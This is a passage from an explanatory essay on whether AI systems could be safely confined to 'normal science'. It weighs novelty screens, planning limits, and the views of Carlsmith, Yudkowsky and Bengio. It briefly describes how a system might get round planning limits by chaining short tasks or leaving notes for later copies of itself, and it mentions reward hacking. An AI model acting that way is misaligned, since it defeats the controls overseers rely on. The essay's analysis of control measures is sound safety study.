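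This exchange shows that a ban on conceptual thinking would make normal science impossible to do well, but not that normal science is full of changes of framework. Correcting the figure for reabsorption doesn't change the rest of neuroscience, and Kuhn would have called it a solved puzzle. But the same sort of suspicion can lead to much larger changes. The standard test of the "goodness of air" misled Priestley and Lavoisier about their new gas, and doubting that test would have been a step towards recognising oxygen. A supervisor who read an AI system's reasoning might see similar thoughts in both cases.

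Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought that Carlsmith should have dropped his categories and described a single spectrum from easy-to-verify to hard-to-verify progress. Wentworth praised Byrnes's account of how the sciences work. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but he still wanted to explain why some research is easier to verify.

Carlsmith could accept a spectrum because his plan only requires people to start with the research that is easiest to check and move to research that is harder to check as their methods improve. A plan to confine AI to normal science also has to specify where to stop, which a continuum makes difficult. Any stopping place may be arbitrary, people may not know where a piece of research belongs until it is finished, and many permitted steps may add up to a forbidden change.

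### Arbitrary lines

Laws contain many arbitrary lines, which often work well enough. People don't suddenly become wiser when they turn eighteen, but a country can still let them vote from that birthday. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A model that took slightly fewer is not noticeably safer, but the threshold lets developers know which rules apply to them.

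A continuous cause can also have a threshold, which gives people a good reason to draw the line in a particular place. In a nuclear chain reaction, suppose that each neutron produces *k* more on average. If *k* is less than 1, a single neutron leads to a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

neutrons. The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when *k* is 0.9, and 100 when *k* is 0.99. Once *k* reaches 1, the sum has no limit. The rising numbers give a warning, too. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, they used neutron counts to predict which layer of graphite and uranium would make the reaction sustain itself.

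Nobody has shown that research becomes dangerous at some threshold of novelty. Yudkowsky did expect something like a threshold in AI systems, which he thought might learn one task so deeply that the ability extended to many others. If there is such a threshold, people may discover where it was only after crossing it, as Watkins said of the amount of anomaly a theory can bear. That is a reason to set a low limit rather than none.

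A limit on novelty is hard to set because novelty, unlike age or computing power, has no agreed unit. The AI results of 2026 on 3SUM, RSA-896 and the Riemann hypothesis each ranked highest on a different scale. People can still make rough judgements without a unit, as they do in patent law. To earn a patent, an invention must not have been obvious to a skilled person in its field, and this rule sets a threshold on something very like a scale of novelty. Examiners and courts apply it every day, though they often disagree. But they judge finished inventions, whereas the confinement plan requires someone to decide before the research begins.

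### Screening tasks in advance

Bohr's puzzle about charged particles would have looked routine to anyone who had to approve it in 1912. Some scientists do expect a revolution. Lavoisier wrote in his laboratory notebook in 1773 that his planned experiments seemed likely to bring about a revolution in physics and chemistry. But many others have expected the same of their work and been wrong.

Suppose nevertheless that somebody built a good screen. In this example, all the numbers are invented. An organisation has 10,000 research tasks for its AI systems, and 10 of them would change a framework. The screen catches 90% of these 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore catches 9 and misses 1, and it raises

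0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 500

false alarms. Of the roughly 509 tasks that it flags, fewer than one in fifty would really have changed a framework. People would soon be tempted to wave flagged tasks through.

The screen would miss one of the ten tasks on average. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it catches all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For a 99% chance of catching all ten, it would need to catch each one with probability 0.99^(1/10), or about 99.9%.

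The organisation could use two screens of the same quality. If their mistakes are independent, the results depend on how it combines them:

| Rule | Framework changes missed, on average | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One screen | 1 | 500 |
| Stop a task if either screen flags it | 0.1 | 974 |
| Stop a task only if both screens flag it | 1.9 | 25 |

Neither rule reduces both kinds of error. The screens' mistakes would probably not be independent either, since both results would be based on the same harmless description of a problem about charged particles.

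It would also be hard to verify that the screen catches 90%. People would have to test it on tasks known to have changed a framework, and they can take decades to learn which tasks did. If the screen caught nine of ten such tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from about 56% to 99.7%.

Supervisors could do better by checking the work repeatedly as it goes on. By the time Bohr published his theory of the atom, a well-informed reader could see that it broke with accepted physics. Repeated checks would have helped less with Planck's work in 1900, because physicists took about a decade to agree that it required revising classical physics.

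A task the screen misses might not be dangerous, however. The argument for confinement was about long-range planning, and a puzzle that unexpectedly overturns a framework need not involve more planning than one that doesn't. An enormous, carefully planned project to solve an ordinary puzzle would rightly pass the screen, because the screen tests only for novelty.

### Many permitted steps

Even a screen that judged each task perfectly would not prevent small changes from adding up to a large one. Toulmin thought most scientific change happens this way, in steps that may each look too small to stop.

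Other regulators have met this problem. Banks in the United States have to report cash deposits of more than $10,000, so some customers used to split large sums into smaller deposits to avoid the report. Congress made this a crime. International guidelines for radiation workers limit the total dose over five years as well as the dose in any one year.

These rules work because money and radiation doses add up in a simple way. Conceptual changes don't, because two small ones may be unrelated or may together make a third unavoidable. Supervisors could compare a field's present framework with that of five years earlier, but they would learn of a revolution only after it had happened.

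Whether such a revolution involved long-range planning by an AI system depends largely on who chose the steps. If people choose each question after seeing the previous result, a system may contribute to a revolution without any plan of its own, much as a telescope does. If the system chooses its own next task, it could carry out a long plan through a series of short tasks.

Yudkowsky noticed a similar weakness in a limit on how much of the past a system can consider. The system could get around the limit if its data or internal state carried traces of earlier events. He also recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and then handled passages of about 4,000. So small steps can defeat a limit on planning too. But supervisors at least know what to look for, such as notes a system leaves for later copies of itself.

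Carlsmith mentions a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which is meant to leave long-term judgment to people. The system learns to do well only on its immediate step, while an overseer judges whether that step is likely to be good in the long run. He cites 2025 work by Farquhar and colleagues, who found that this kind of training can reduce reward hacking, in which a system cheats to get a high score.

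### Limits on planning, permissions and subject

The history of science gives little support to the premise that changing a framework requires long-range planning. Roentgen, for example, discovered X-rays by accident. The discovery of the Higgs boson was probably normal science in Kuhn's terms, yet it took enormous planning. The European laboratory CERN approved the collider in 1994, and physicists announced the particle in 2012.

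One could object that no individual physicist had to plan the whole search for the Higgs boson. Carlsmith makes a similar point about AI, that a field can have a distant goal even if each system in it works only on limited tasks with short-term targets. But this applies equally to revolutionary research, since a system could suggest a new theory in answer to a single question and people could spend the next twenty years testing it.

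If planning and novelty vary independently, someone worried about AI planning should limit planning itself. Bengio and colleagues list several ways to make agents less dangerous. Developers can restrict a system's knowledge to one subject, narrow the range of actions it can take, or limit it to short-term planning. They can also have a second, more trustworthy AI estimate the probability that each proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability is too high.

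Most of these limits are points on a continuous scale, as a limit on novelty would be. A planning period can be an hour or a year, and a system may have access to one laboratory instrument or fifty. But supervisors can set such a limit before the research starts, and can often check it without understanding the science. The same one-hour limit and list of permitted actions can apply whether the system works on a routine calculation or a new theory of gravity. A limit on subject is vaguer, because fields overlap, but people can usually tell chemistry from computer security before they know what a chemist will discover.

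It is uncertain how well these limits would work. Yudkowsky saw no obvious difference in safety between a superintelligent system sending its molecular designs straight to a laboratory and a person reading them and typing them in. Bengio and colleagues try to avoid that problem by removing all goals from the system. They would train it on an objective that doesn't depend on its effects in the world, so that it has no reason to influence the people who read its answers. Neither position depends on whether normal and revolutionary science lie on a continuum.

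### The premises and the four claims

If normal and revolutionary science do not differ in kind, none of the three premises has to fail, although the ones about planning become matters of degree. The less novel a piece of research is, the less planning it might require, and a cautious limit on novelty could still make AI safer.

If normal and revolutionary science do not occupy separate periods, people cannot label a whole field as one or the other in advance. Einstein, for example, was searching for new foundations while most physicists were solving puzzles. An organisation that wanted to confine AI to normal science would therefore have to judge tasks one at a time, rather than allow AI into any field that is currently without upheaval.

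Judging an AI's tasks one at a time also fails if a revolution can happen in stages. Galison and Laudan argued that a community may replace its theory, instruments and aims in separate steps. Each reviewer would then see only one step. People might be able to tell in advance whether a single task is normal science, but not whether the whole programme is.

The most important claim is that people can tell at the time whether the science under way is normal or revolutionary. If they can't, they can't tell beforehand either, and a plan to confine AI to normal science has no way to sort its tasks. This is true however sharp the divide is. A hen's egg is either fertile or not, for example, but the two kinds look the same from the outside when newly laid. Kuhn himself had effectively given up the claim that people can tell at the time by 1990.

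So the continuum does not defeat the plan. People could enforce a limit on a continuous scale if they could reliably measure novelty in advance, and even a sharp divide would be useless if they could see it only in hindsight. Cases like Roentgen's also show that the premise that changing a framework always requires long-range planning is false. Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about whether puzzle-solving can be done without dangerous planning, and none of the four claims about scientific change would settle that question.
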